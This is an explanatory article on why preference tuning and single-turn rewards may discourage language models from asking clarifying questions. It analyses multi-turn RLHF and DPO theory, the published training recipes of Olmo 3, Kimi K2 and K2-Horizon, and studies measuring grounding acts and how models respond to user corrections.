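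The value of asking also depends on what the model does with the user's response. If the model ignored the clarification and guessed, it would be right 45% of the time, and asking would be worth 0.35, less than answering at once. Raters who see only the first reply must guess how the user will react and what the model will do next, which *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* describes as very hard. The paper gives a similar example from bargaining, where a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake on its own but make sense as part of a strategy.

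### When single-turn optimisation is enough

A developer could apply the remedy within the ordinary RLHF code by replacing the score $r_\phi(x,y)$ with the Q-value $Q^\pi(h,y)$, where $\pi$ is the current policy. If training produces a new policy $\pi'$ whose replies have higher Q-values at each turn, the whole conversation improves as well.

To see why, let the new policy hold a conversation, and at each point write down $V^\pi$, the reward that the old policy would average from there. Set $V^\pi(h_{T+1})$ equal to the final reward. The changes from turn to turn add up to the total change:

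$$R(h_{T+1})-V^\pi(h_1)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V^\pi(h_{t+1})-V^\pi(h_t)\big]$$

Averaging over the user's next message turns $V^\pi(h_{t+1})$ into $Q^\pi(h_t,y_t)$. Averaging over everything else gives

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(Q^\pi(h_t,y_t)-V^\pi(h_t)\big)\right]$$

Each term compares the new policy's reply with the old policy's average reply to the same history. If the new policy does at least as well on average as the old one at every history, no term can lower the total. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) proves this for discounted rewards and uses it to turn multi-turn training into a series of single-turn problems.

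In the worked example, the reference model asks a clarifying question 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1. With Q-values as scores, the formula for the best RLHF policy gives a model that asks 79% of the time if misunderstood users never correct it, and 6% if they always do. The objective and the code are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the scores. Wu and colleagues score a reply by the average reward of simulated continuations, which estimates a Q-value, and use these scores in ordinary PPO or DPO.

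Single-turn training is therefore limited by both its scores and its histories. The histories matter because the average in the last equation covers the conversations that the new policy produces. Improving replies to the dataset's histories doesn't guarantee better replies to histories that only the new policy creates. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose to deploy each new policy, log its conversations with users, fit new Q-values to the outcomes and train again.

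#### Errors in the Q-values

In practice a model has to estimate the Q-values, and small errors can add up. Jiang and colleagues show that if every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth and training optimises the policy perfectly against the estimates, the new policy can be worse than the old one by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\epsilon$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9. This is a worst case, but $\epsilon$ has to cover every reply the policy might give, including kinds that the logs don't contain.

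If the deployed model almost never asks clarifying questions, the logs contain few examples of what happens when it does, so estimates of a question's value are little more than guesses. Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting data with a more varied policy, for example by prompting the model to adopt random personas. The logs then come from a different policy than the one being trained, so the estimates must be corrected for the difference.

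Q-values also depend on how the model currently behaves in later turns. If it ignores clarifications, a low Q-value for asking is correct, and a round of training teaches the model to ask even less. It may later learn to use clarifications well, but by then its new logs contain too few questions to reveal that asking has become worthwhile. Improving turn by turn never makes the model worse if the Q-values are exact, but if they are estimated from its own logs, the model can keep asking too rarely.

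Jiang and colleagues compared Q-values with immediate rewards in six negotiation games, such as haggling over a second-hand item or dividing up camping supplies. Both players were copies of Qwen2.5 7B, but only one was trained. With the same optimiser, Q-values gave better results in five of the six games. The difference was clearest in a game about a joint project, where the average return was 0.65 with Q-values and 0.55 with immediate rewards. In several other games, the gap was within the variation between runs. In four games, the model trained on Q-values learned to ask for its partner's priorities and make a complete offer sooner, although the training did not reward the questions themselves. However, a language model is easier to learn from than a person because its reactions are more uniform.

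### Whether annotators already look ahead

Knox and colleagues question whether single-turn labels are short-sighted. They start from regret, the amount by which a choice falls short of the best one available. They illustrate it with two short paths in a task where the walker loses 1 point per step. Both paths lose 2 points, but one is part of the best route and the other leaves the walker 4 points worse off. Most people would prefer the first path.

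For a reply, the negative of regret is the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(h,y)=Q^*(h,y)-V^*(h)$$

where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ assume the best possible behaviour from then on. The best reply has an advantage of 0 and every other reply has a negative one. In the worked example with $p_c$ at 0, asking gets 0 and answering gets −0.35. If annotators compare replies in this way, the reward model learns $A^*$, and a policy that simply picks the highest-scoring reply at each turn is optimal for the whole conversation. The code is the same as in ordinary RLHF. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 would then do no harm, because the scores would already contain the future.

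Knox and co-authors had earlier found that regret predicted a set of human preferences better than the sum of rewards did. But the experiments in the 2023 paper use small grid worlds with artificial preferences that the team generated from regret, so they can't show how people judge chat replies. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same case for language models, arguing that human feedback is "inherently prospective and counterfactual". It proposes a regret-based variant of DPO.

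An annotator who judged by regret would have to estimate $p_c$, which *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* describes as difficult. The judgment would also depend on which assistant the annotator imagined continuing the conversation. Regret compares a reply with the best possible play, so a clarifying question gets full credit even if the actual model would ignore the user's answer. In the example, the annotator would value the question at 0.8, although it is worth only 0.35 with that model. The argument is most convincing for short, familiar exchanges, where experienced annotators know what usually follows, and much weaker for consequences that appear ten turns later.

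If annotators do judge by regret, it becomes risky to make training conversation-level by adding up an existing single-turn reward model's scores over the conversation. Comparisons only determine scores up to a constant, since adding 1 to every score changes no comparison. The constant is harmless for a single reply, but when scores are summed over a conversation, a constant of 1 rewards the model for every extra turn, and a constant of −1 rewards it for finishing early. In 1,080 grid-world runs, Knox and colleagues compared summing the scores with picking the best-scoring move. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and an accidental bias for or against finishing predicted which did better in 73 of those.

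### Why DPO's normalising term cancels

As in the derivation of the DPO loss, a reply's reward is a log-ratio term, $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for that reward. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt.

In the opening football example, the reference model asked one time in ten, the reward for answering was 1 higher than for asking, and $\beta$ was 0.5. With these values, $\beta\log Z(x)$ is about 0.955. The log-ratio terms are 0.045 for answering and −0.955 for asking. They differ by exactly 1 because $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, so we don't need to know its value.

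Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. Q-values and advantages are therefore interchangeable when comparing two replies to the same history, because they differ only by $V(h)$. This term cancels only when replies are compared in pairs. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that when each prompt has a single rated reply, as with a thumbs-up button, the term remains and has to be learned during training.

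All of this also holds when $x$ is the history partway through a conversation. At any turn, two replies to the same history have equal $Z(h_t)$, and the reward can be a Q-value. Gao and colleagues use this in their training method, REFUEL, which branches two conversations from one shared history.

#### Whole conversations and the user's luck

Comparing two entire conversations is harder because their histories differ after the opening message. One apparent solution is to use the probability of the whole conversation in the DPO loss. The user's words are equally probable under the trained and reference policies, since both face the same user, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio. This leaves only the sum of the log-ratios of the model's own replies.

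Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, show that something is missing. Let $V_\beta(h)$ be the best average reward obtainable from history $h$ onwards, after subtracting the KL penalty. It plays the role that $\beta\log Z(x)$ plays for a single reply. At each turn, the log-ratio term for the model's reply equals its Q-value minus $V_\beta(h_t)$, and the Q-value is the average of $V_\beta(h_{t+1})$ over the user's possible messages. Adding up the turns, and counting the user's closing message as well, gives

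$$R(h_{T+1})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)}+V_\beta(h_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V_\beta(h_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[V_\beta(h_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

where $V_\beta(h_{T+1})$ is again the final reward. Two conversations with the same opening share $V_\beta(h_1)$, which cancels as before. The last sum doesn't cancel. Each of its terms is the gap between how good the situation is after the user's actual message and how good it was expected to be on average. In other words, it measures luck.

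The worked example shows what happens if training does not account for luck. Suppose misunderstood users never correct the model and there is no KL penalty. In one conversation, the model guesses the user's meaning without asking, happens to be right, and answers correctly, for a reward of 1. In another, it asks first and then answers correctly, for a reward of 0.9. The direct answer earns 0.1 more. Answering directly earns 0.35 less than asking on average, but in this pair luck gave it a 0.45 advantage.

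If each pair matches a random conversation that began with an answer against a random one that began with a question, and the judge always picks the one with the higher reward, the answer wins 50.5% of the time. DPO on those labels would slightly favour answering, although asking is worth 0.8 and answering only 0.45. The result depends on how the judge treats small differences. If the judge chose at random whenever the rewards were only 0.1 apart, the question would win 72.5% of the time. Comparing Q-values, which average the reward over many continuations, would favour the question every time.

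The luck terms vanish if the user is deterministic, meaning that the transcript determines the next message. Xiong and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output, and the same code gives the same output each time. Their version of DPO for whole conversations is exact in that setting, but they say it is biased when a human or another model writes the user's messages. The condition also excludes the cases that matter most here, because a clarifying question is worth asking only if the user could give more than one answer.

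Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate the values and subtracting the luck from each comparison, but they leave this for future work. It would bring back much of the complexity that DPO was meant to avoid. Knox and colleagues handle the same problem by defining regret to correct for the luck in each random step, so a good decision with an unlucky outcome still has no regret.

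*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) derives a multi-turn loss from a different constraint on the policy. Its normalising constant is the same at every turn, but it doesn't cancel directly when the two conversations being compared have different numbers of turns. The paper removes the constant with an extra step, and the resulting loss gives earlier replies more weight. Conversations usually differ in length when one model asks a clarifying question and the other answers straight away.

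## What published training recipes reward

Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, described Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B as "optimized for chat, tool use, & multi-turn dialogue", according to VentureBeat. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the model family's technical report, states that the two conversations in each multi-turn preference pair differ only in the last reply. Both descriptions can be true, and the answers to four questions show what such a recipe rewards.

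1. Does the history hold several turns? If so, the model can learn to use what the user said earlier, though not necessarily to ask for it.
2. Who wrote the earlier assistant turns? If another model did, covariate shift is likely.
3. Which turns receive reward? A recipe may score the last reply, each reply separately or the finished conversation. The test is whether the way a conversation ends changes the credit for a question asked near its start.
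4. Does anyone answer the model during training? If nobody does, users' reactions can affect training only through scores prepared in advance, like Zhang and colleagues' double-turn labels.

The fourth question concerns training and not data collection, so the live chats in which Anthropic's crowdworkers labelled replies don't count.

The answers can also differ between stages of a training pipeline, so it makes little sense to ask these questions about a model as a whole. Developers now use preference tuning alongside reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, scoring by written rubrics, and practice with tools. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* calls checkable rewards the standard and cites DeepSeek's and Kimi's reports for the use of rubrics on open-ended tasks.

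### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Ai2 released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for Olmo 3, which makes the model unusually easy to examine. The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on about 260,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on about 172,000.

The preference labels in the DPO stage come from language models. For many pairs, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred reply and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one, and no judge compared the two. For others, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of models that always included weak ones, and the worst reply became the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues found that a wide quality gap within each pair mattered a great deal. Adding weak models and choosing the worst reply raised the average benchmark score from 55.4 to 57.4.

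The pairs that nobody judged reward whatever the large model does more often than the small one. If the large model asks "soccer or American football?" and the small one names a player, DPO will favour asking. If both name a player, the pair contains no information about asking. Short-sighted annotators who mark questions down, the usual explanation for missing questions, can't be directly responsible here, although the large model may have picked up its own habits from preference training.

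Two sets of 5,000 prompts supply multi-turn histories. In the first, a language model extended an original prompt with follow-up requests. In the second, the earlier user turns are related but independent questions, or paraphrases of the final prompt, each with an answer attached, so the user never reacts to anything the assistant has said. Such histories can teach a model to pick out what is relevant, but they contain no example of the assistant asking a question that led to a better answer.

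Ettinger and colleagues varied only the last turn because, when two conversations differ in several places, it is unclear which turn made one better.

These two sets make up about 4% of the DPO prompts, and other sources may contain conversations too. *GAW-PO* (2026), a study of DPO that reuses the data, kept only short, single-turn pairs in English, which left 80% of the data. Between about 4% and 20% of the pairs therefore have several turns of history.

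To stop the model from becoming wordy, the team limited the difference in length between the two replies to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. This limit may have protected clarifying questions by accident, because it removes pairs in which a long answer beats a one-line question.

#### Reinforcement learning after DPO

In the next stage the model writes a group of $G$ responses to each prompt $x$, and each response $y_i$ receives a score $r(x,y_i)$. Training then uses the response's advantage over its group:

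$$A_i = r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x,y_j)$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. For a mathematics problem, $r$ is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Suppose six of eight responses are right, one is wrong and one asks what a symbol means. The average reward is 0.75, so the clarifying question and the wrong answer both get an advantage of −0.75.

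That is reasonable for a well-posed problem, because there was nothing to ask, but the same rule would apply if the problem had left something out. A preference annotator could at least have favoured a good question, whereas an answer checker cannot. In this respect, reinforcement learning on checkable answers is more strictly single-turn than the preference labels it now accompanies. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty at this stage.

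General chat makes up 29% of the prompts. A language model scores each response to these prompts between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. Without a reference, the scoring model can reward a clarifying question, but no user replies during training, so the score depends on a guess about where the question would lead, just as annotators' ratings do.

The team chose data mixes and checkpoints largely by average benchmark scores, along with response length and informal trials it calls "vibe tests". In nearly all the benchmarks, too, the model gets one request and is graded on one answer. The exception is a function-calling test that involves simulated users. The team would probably have rejected a data mix that taught the model to ask better questions but lowered its mathematics score by a point, unless someone noticed the improvement in the informal trials.

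### Why tool steps are not user turns

Olmo 3's tool-use demonstrations come in two kinds. In about 29,000 of them, a model uses real search tools to answer a single user message, and three quarters of the web-search examples need several interactions with the tools. In another 200,000, language models wrote the user's messages, the tools' outputs and the assistant's replies. Of these, 42.3% have several user turns and 23.8% have several tool steps per request. Ettinger and colleagues call the first property multi-turn and the second multi-step, but descriptions of "multi-turn" agent training often don't distinguish between them.

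A search engine can supply the salaries of both Ronaldo and Burrow, but it can't show which sport the user had in mind. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict how an agent's surroundings will respond, also separates the external environment, made up of websites, code and tools, from the user, whose preferences and intentions develop over a dialogue.

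People also react in ways that tools don't. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), the simulated user can occasionally change its mind or stay vague about what it wants. It sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls or their results, so an acknowledgement such as "I've cancelled the first flight and kept the second" is useful to it but would serve no purpose in a terminal. An extra question also takes up the user's attention and may drive them away, whereas an extra search uses some computing time.

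Suppose an agent receives one request, makes fifty tool calls and earns a reward if its program passes the tests. The first call can get credit for a result forty-nine calls later, but the objective still doesn't cover any further user turns. If the request was incomplete, the agent has to look up the missing detail or guess, because nobody is there to answer a question. Long practice at this may well teach a model to check before it acts, for example by listing a folder's contents before deleting anything. The length of the tool sequence is no evidence either way about whether the model also learns to ask the owner.

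Conversations between software agents don't settle whether training rewards interactive skill either. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes more kinds of specialised agents working in parallel, but a message between agents is still not a reply from the person who made the request.

### Kimi K2: simulated users in the demonstrations

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used simulated users to generate tool-use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. Language models played users with different personalities and writing styles, and conversed with thousands of artificial agents. A simulator supplied the tools' outputs, including partial failures. A judge then checked each finished conversation against a rubric for the task, and only the successful ones entered the training data.

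This selection is based on the whole conversation, although supervised fine-tuning is usually thought of as plain imitation. If an agent asked which of two bookings to cancel and then cancelled the right one, Kimi K2 learned from both the question and the cancellation. But this credits individual turns crudely, because a pointless question is kept if the conversation succeeded, and a good one is discarded if the agent later made an unrelated mistake. Kimi K2 also learned from histories that these agents produced, so covariate shift remains possible. Kimi says on its site that the pipeline prepares for reinforcement learning, but the technical report describes simulated users only as a source of demonstrations.

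Kimi K2's reinforcement learning uses checkable tasks such as mathematics, logic puzzles and software repairs. The software tasks run in sandboxes, isolated computers where the model's code must pass tests. For safety training, an attacking model repeatedly rewrites prompts to provoke harmful responses. Of these, the safety training is closest to working with a partner who reacts, but the attacking model is used to find weaknesses and has no request that Kimi K2 could clarify by asking a question.

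Creative writing and other open-ended tasks have no such tests, so Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own responses against written rubrics, and the results serve as the reward. Moonshot first trained the model as a judge on public and in-house preference datasets, so preference labels still influence the reward even though the recipe has no separate DPO stage.

The rubrics state some choices that preference labels leave implicit. One favours "a single, well-defined answer" when the user expects a choice. On the football question, this would penalise both a clarifying question and a reply that covers both sports. Another rubric rewards judicious follow-up questions. The prescribed rules also penalise disclaimers and hedging. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that the scheme may favour confident responses to ambiguous requests, the same tendency that critics attribute to human annotators.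 Here the bias comes from the written criteria, so changing the annotators' view of the conversation would not remove it.

### K2-Horizon: simulated users in reinforcement learning

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, unrelated to Kimi K2 despite the name, that goes further. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, began post-training as five separate experts, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. Each expert acted in an environment (a sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user), and a verifier scored the outcome.

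Training is conversation-level when the environment includes a simulated user. The model writes its own earlier turns, the simulator answers them, and a question the model asks can earn credit from the final result. The verifier only has to check that the task ended well, for instance that the right booking was cancelled, and doesn't need to reward questions in general.

After this training, the team merged the experts' weights into one model, which kept most of each expert's gains, and then fine-tuned it on demonstrations to fill remaining gaps before release. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and the final fine-tuning took 8.6. A habit learned with a simulated user could have been lost during the merging or the fine-tuning, so evidence from the released model is needed to show whether it remained.

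Preference pairs play only a minor role in this family. The 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models tended to repeat themselves after long training, so the team added a brief preference stage using pairs drawn from the models' own repetitive text. These pairs ignore the user's next message, but they were only meant to reduce repetition.

Other developers still use preference tuning more broadly. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 8B went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage. Kimi's newer model seems closer to K2-Horizon. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as central to post-training. The *Kimi K3* research notes, compiled by outsiders, list nine expert models followed by distillation, which trains a single model to match the experts on text it writes itself. The notes mention no separate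 preference stage, though a short outline could easily omit one.

### How far the single-turn claim reaches

| Stage | Several turns in the history? | Who wrote the earlier assistant turns? | What receives the reward? | Who answers during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | In 4–20% of pairs | Language models, in the two multi-turn sets | The last reply | Nobody |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, reinforcement learning | Not stated, though the data are public | Not stated | One response | Nobody |
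| Kimi K2, tool-use demonstrations | Yes | Artificial agents | No reward; a judge keeps or discards the whole conversation | Nobody, though a simulated user answered the agents |
| Kimi K2, checkable tasks | Not stated | Not stated | A response or a completed task | Sandboxes, for software |
| Kimi K2, rubric scoring | Not stated | Not stated | One response | Nobody |
| K2-Horizon 375B, reinforcement learning | Yes, with a simulated user | The model itself | The outcome of the task | A tool, a search engine or a simulated user |

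The claim that training rewards only single answers describes Olmo 3's preference tuning well. It also describes most of Olmo 3's later reinforcement learning, so replacing preference labels with checkable answers or rubrics does not by itself extend the reward beyond a single turn. The claim is false for K2-Horizon's training with simulated users. Kimi K2 falls in between, because it imitates demonstrations selected on the basis of whole conversations, but its training rewards open-ended responses one at a time.

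A single training pipeline can encourage questions in one setting and discourage them in another. An agent that practises changing flight bookings with a simulated customer may learn to ask which flight the customer means. If a user in an ordinary chat asks who the highest-paid football player is, the same model may name one player without asking which kind of football the user means, because another training stage rewarded a single decisive answer. When a developer says it trains with simulated users, it is worth asking which tasks involve them and what training comes afterwards.

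These recipes also don't show what every large developer does. Answering the same questions about GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen models requires their own documentation, and a citation for rubric rewards leaves most of those questions open. Lambert observes that developers of commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini withhold full details, so readers can't infer from "RLHF" in a model's description that its whole pipeline was single-turn, or from "agentic" that anyone answered the model's questions during training.

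## Tests of clarifying, follow-up and repair after preference tuning

Training recipes show what developers reward, but only tests of finished models can show whether the models ask clarifying questions, follow up and accept corrections. A Stanford team made an early attempt at such a test in 2023 with *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, which used 100 online conversations from each of three collections. In the first, crowdworkers comforted people in distress; in the second, teachers gave one-to-one English lessons; and in the third, one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity.

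A model received the real conversation up to each of the helper's turns, plus a short instruction such as to play a therapist, and wrote its own version of the next message. GPT-4 then sorted the human and model messages into clarifying questions, follow-up questions, acknowledgements and everything else. In one lesson, a student explained that she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked whether she meant a head girl, while GPT-3.5 congratulated her and remarked on the responsibility.

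According to the paper, GPT-3.5 produced 77.5% fewer grounding acts than people did, averaged across reductions of 64.3% for follow-ups, 83.4% for acknowledgements and 84.8% for clarifying questions. However, the paper's rates for each dataset imply smaller average reductions for follow-ups and acknowledgements, of about 48% and 76%. People giving emotional support asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages, against 10.8% for GPT-3.5, but in the English lessons the rates were almost equal, at 12.0% for people and 11.6% for GPT-3.5.

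Much of the gap was in showing empathy. The team read 160 messages in which a person had used a grounding act and GPT-3.5 had not. Among those that fitted a category, 44% lacked an empathetic acknowledgement, and only 8% lacked a question to resolve an ambiguity. A message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, so "I understand" counted but "I understand, and here is what you could try" did not. Chatbots usually write the longer kind, so this definition also widened the gap.

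### What changed during DPO

To look for the cause, the team trained Mistral 7B, an open model, in two stages and repeated the emotional-support test on ten checkpoints from each. Supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat had no consistent effect on how well the model's grounding acts matched people's. During DPO on UltraFeedback, this agreement fell steadily. Its correlation with training steps was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

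Agreement here means Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The term $p_o$ is the share of turns on which the person and the model match, meaning that both use the act or neither does. The term $p_e$ is the share that would match if each used the act at its usual rate but at random moments. A model that asked follow-ups in a random 12% of turns would match the human supporters 67% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

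The team also tested Archangel, a set of Llama models that other researchers had trained on human preference data, including Anthropic's. Archangel extends the test to human preferences, since the labels in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, and to PPO as well as DPO. The table gives the percentage of messages in the emotional-support test that contained each act.

| Writer | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
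|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B, then DPO | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.2 | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama 7B, then DPO | 11.2 | 16.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama 7B, then PPO | 12.1 | 14.1 | 2.6 |

Follow-up questions became rarer in all three comparisons, but clarifying questions and acknowledgments did not consistently decline. DPO made Mistral acknowledge more often than people do, and the share of its messages with any grounding act rose from 32.6% to 36.0%. *Grounding Gaps* reports that PPO lowered the rate of grounding acts by 7.0% on average in the Llama models, but that average includes a 15% rise in clarifying questions. The paper's general claim that preference training reduces grounding acts therefore holds mainly for follow-up questions.

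Critics of single-turn training care most about clarifying questions, but these were too rare here to support any conclusion. The test had about 1,100 supporter turns, so Mistral's rates correspond to roughly five clarifying questions before DPO and ten after. A correlation of −0.78 between training steps and the timing of so few messages is very weak evidence.

#### Fewer questions or worse timing

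Kappa falls when a model asks at the wrong moments, but it can also fall simply because the model asks less. The published figures are enough to tell these apart. If people use an act in a share $h$ of turns and the model in a share $m$, the formula for kappa can be rearranged to give $b$, the share of turns in which both use it:

$$b = hm+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,(h+m-2hm)$$

Dividing $b$ by $m$ gives the share of the model's questions that came where the person also asked one, and dividing it by $h$ gives the share of the person's questions that the model matched. For follow-ups, assuming that kappa covers all supporter turns together, the results are:

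| Model | Kappa | Model's follow-ups that coincide with a person's | Person's follow-ups that the model matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised | 0.18 | 45% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B, then DPO | 0.15 | 45% | 26% |
| Llama 7B, supervised | 0.19 | 50% | 27% |
| Llama 7B, then DPO | 0.12 | 46% | 18% |
| Llama 7B, then PPO | 0.13 | 46% | 20% |

Random timing would give 28% in the third column. Mistral produced fewer follow-ups after DPO, but they were as well placed as before. The Llama results are much the same, and their drop in placement is well within the margin of error (for Mistral, seven to nine points either way). But the share of Mistral's acknowledgements that coincided with a person's, calculated the same way, fell from 37% to 27%, because DPO made the model acknowledge things at many moments when the supporters did not.

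#### How far the decline can be trusted

The team started DPO from the supervised checkpoint with the highest agreement. The best of ten noisy scores is partly luck, so the next measurement would probably have been lower even if DPO had no effect. That would explain a single drop at the start better than a decline over ten checkpoints. But neighbouring checkpoints from one run are very similar, so treating them as separate observations makes the trend look more certain than it is.

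The study also had no control run, such as three more epochs of supervised training or DPO on pairs in which the better reply asked a question. The fall in follow-ups could therefore come from DPO in general, the length of training, or the contents of UltraFeedback, where questions are less common in the preferred replies. UltraFeedback is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the Llama results came from different data. But those results still can't separate the effect of single-turn labels from that of other parts of preference training, because no model in the study was trained on labels that took later turns into account.

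### Asking the model to ask

*Grounding Gaps* also tested a simpler remedy, a prompt telling GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions and acknowledge what people say, without overdoing any of these. Follow-ups rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, about 1.5 times the human supporters' rate. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2%, and they agreed with people's slightly less than chance would predict. The paper describes the result as overeager and concludes that prompting alone is unlikely to close the gap.

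That verdict seems harsh for follow-ups. Kappa roughly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.26, the highest of any model in the study. The calculation above suggests that the prompted model matched 64% of the supporters' follow-ups, up from 18%, while the share of its own questions that coincided with a person's fell only from 47% to 42%. More than half of its questions came when the person asked none, but the test could not show whether these extra questions were annoying or useful, because nobody replied to them.

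### People as the yardstick

Competent people don't agree closely on when to ask either. The team recruited people who worked as therapists or counsellors and had two of them each write the next message in the same 50 conversations. Their kappa was 0.36 for follow-ups and 0.29 for acknowledgements. A model with a kappa of 0.26 is therefore nearer to the human level than it seems when compared with perfect agreement, a kappa of 1.

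It matters even more which people the models are compared with. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) later studied logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and users clarified in 6% of theirs, so the paper claims that models clarify three times less often than humans. But users and assistants have different jobs, and when people posed as an automated assistant in a third dataset, they too asked for clarification in only 2% of turns.

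Other differences in the logs are harder to dismiss. Chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for people playing assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding or reworded their request in 23% of messages to chatbots and 7% of messages to people. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of opening exchanges led to some kind of correction, but after one correction the chance of another was 30%. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of conversation involved different tasks, so the assistants' behavior does not explain all of these results.

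The Rifts benchmark contains 1,740 opening messages from ChatGPT logs, and a model should respond to each with a clarifying question, a follow-up question or neither. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random guessing. A model that never asked anything would score about the same, because it would be right only on the messages that need no question. Some of the benchmark's correct answers are also debatable. Under its rules, "What causes tailbone pain?" calls for a clarifying question, but many people would rather just get the list of causes.

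A broader study suggests that models' agreement with people may fall for reasons that have little to do with conversation. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word. The researchers measured the probability a model gave to each participant's response, and compared base models with the assistants built from them.

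The assistants nearly always predicted people's responses less accurately than the base models did. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But it grew across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while base models got better at the task. Binz and colleagues checked whether the assistants were merely too confident in the most common response, and found that this could not be the only cause.

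None of these experiments asked a model to help anyone, and the comparison covers all of post-training, not preference tuning alone, so the result doesn't show a loss of interactive skill. An assistant that reasons better than the average participant will be worse at predicting that participant's mistakes, which isn't a flaw in an assistant. The finding is more worrying for anyone who uses an assistant to play the user, as simulators in training do. It also means that a lower kappa after DPO might partly reflect the same general drift away from human behaviour, rather than a change specific to conversation.

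Neither study measured whether users were better off. An experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that more grounding acts are not always better, because the assistant's questions made people more satisfied but less careful. Participants pointed out only 23% of the errors in parts of the plan that the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% of the errors elsewhere.

### Repair after a wrong answer

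Repair is easier to score, because a correction is either right or wrong. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models about 5,100 short mathematics problems, half of which had no solution. One unsolvable problem was how many crayons Faye had if she put −6 of them in each row. After the model answered, a scripted user replied with "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer repeated, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", which was wrong for every problem.

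On solvable problems, every model but Mistral 7B scored at least 95% with its first answers. On unsolvable ones, all five models gave a number more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the difficulty in 70% of its wrong answers, and Phi-4 did so in 42%.

The models then reacted to the user in very different ways. The ranges in the table cover the three versions of the user's reply.

| Model | Right answers to solvable problems that the model kept | Wrong answers to unsolvable problems that it put right |
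|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 13–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 57–69% | 45–52% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | about 20–30% |

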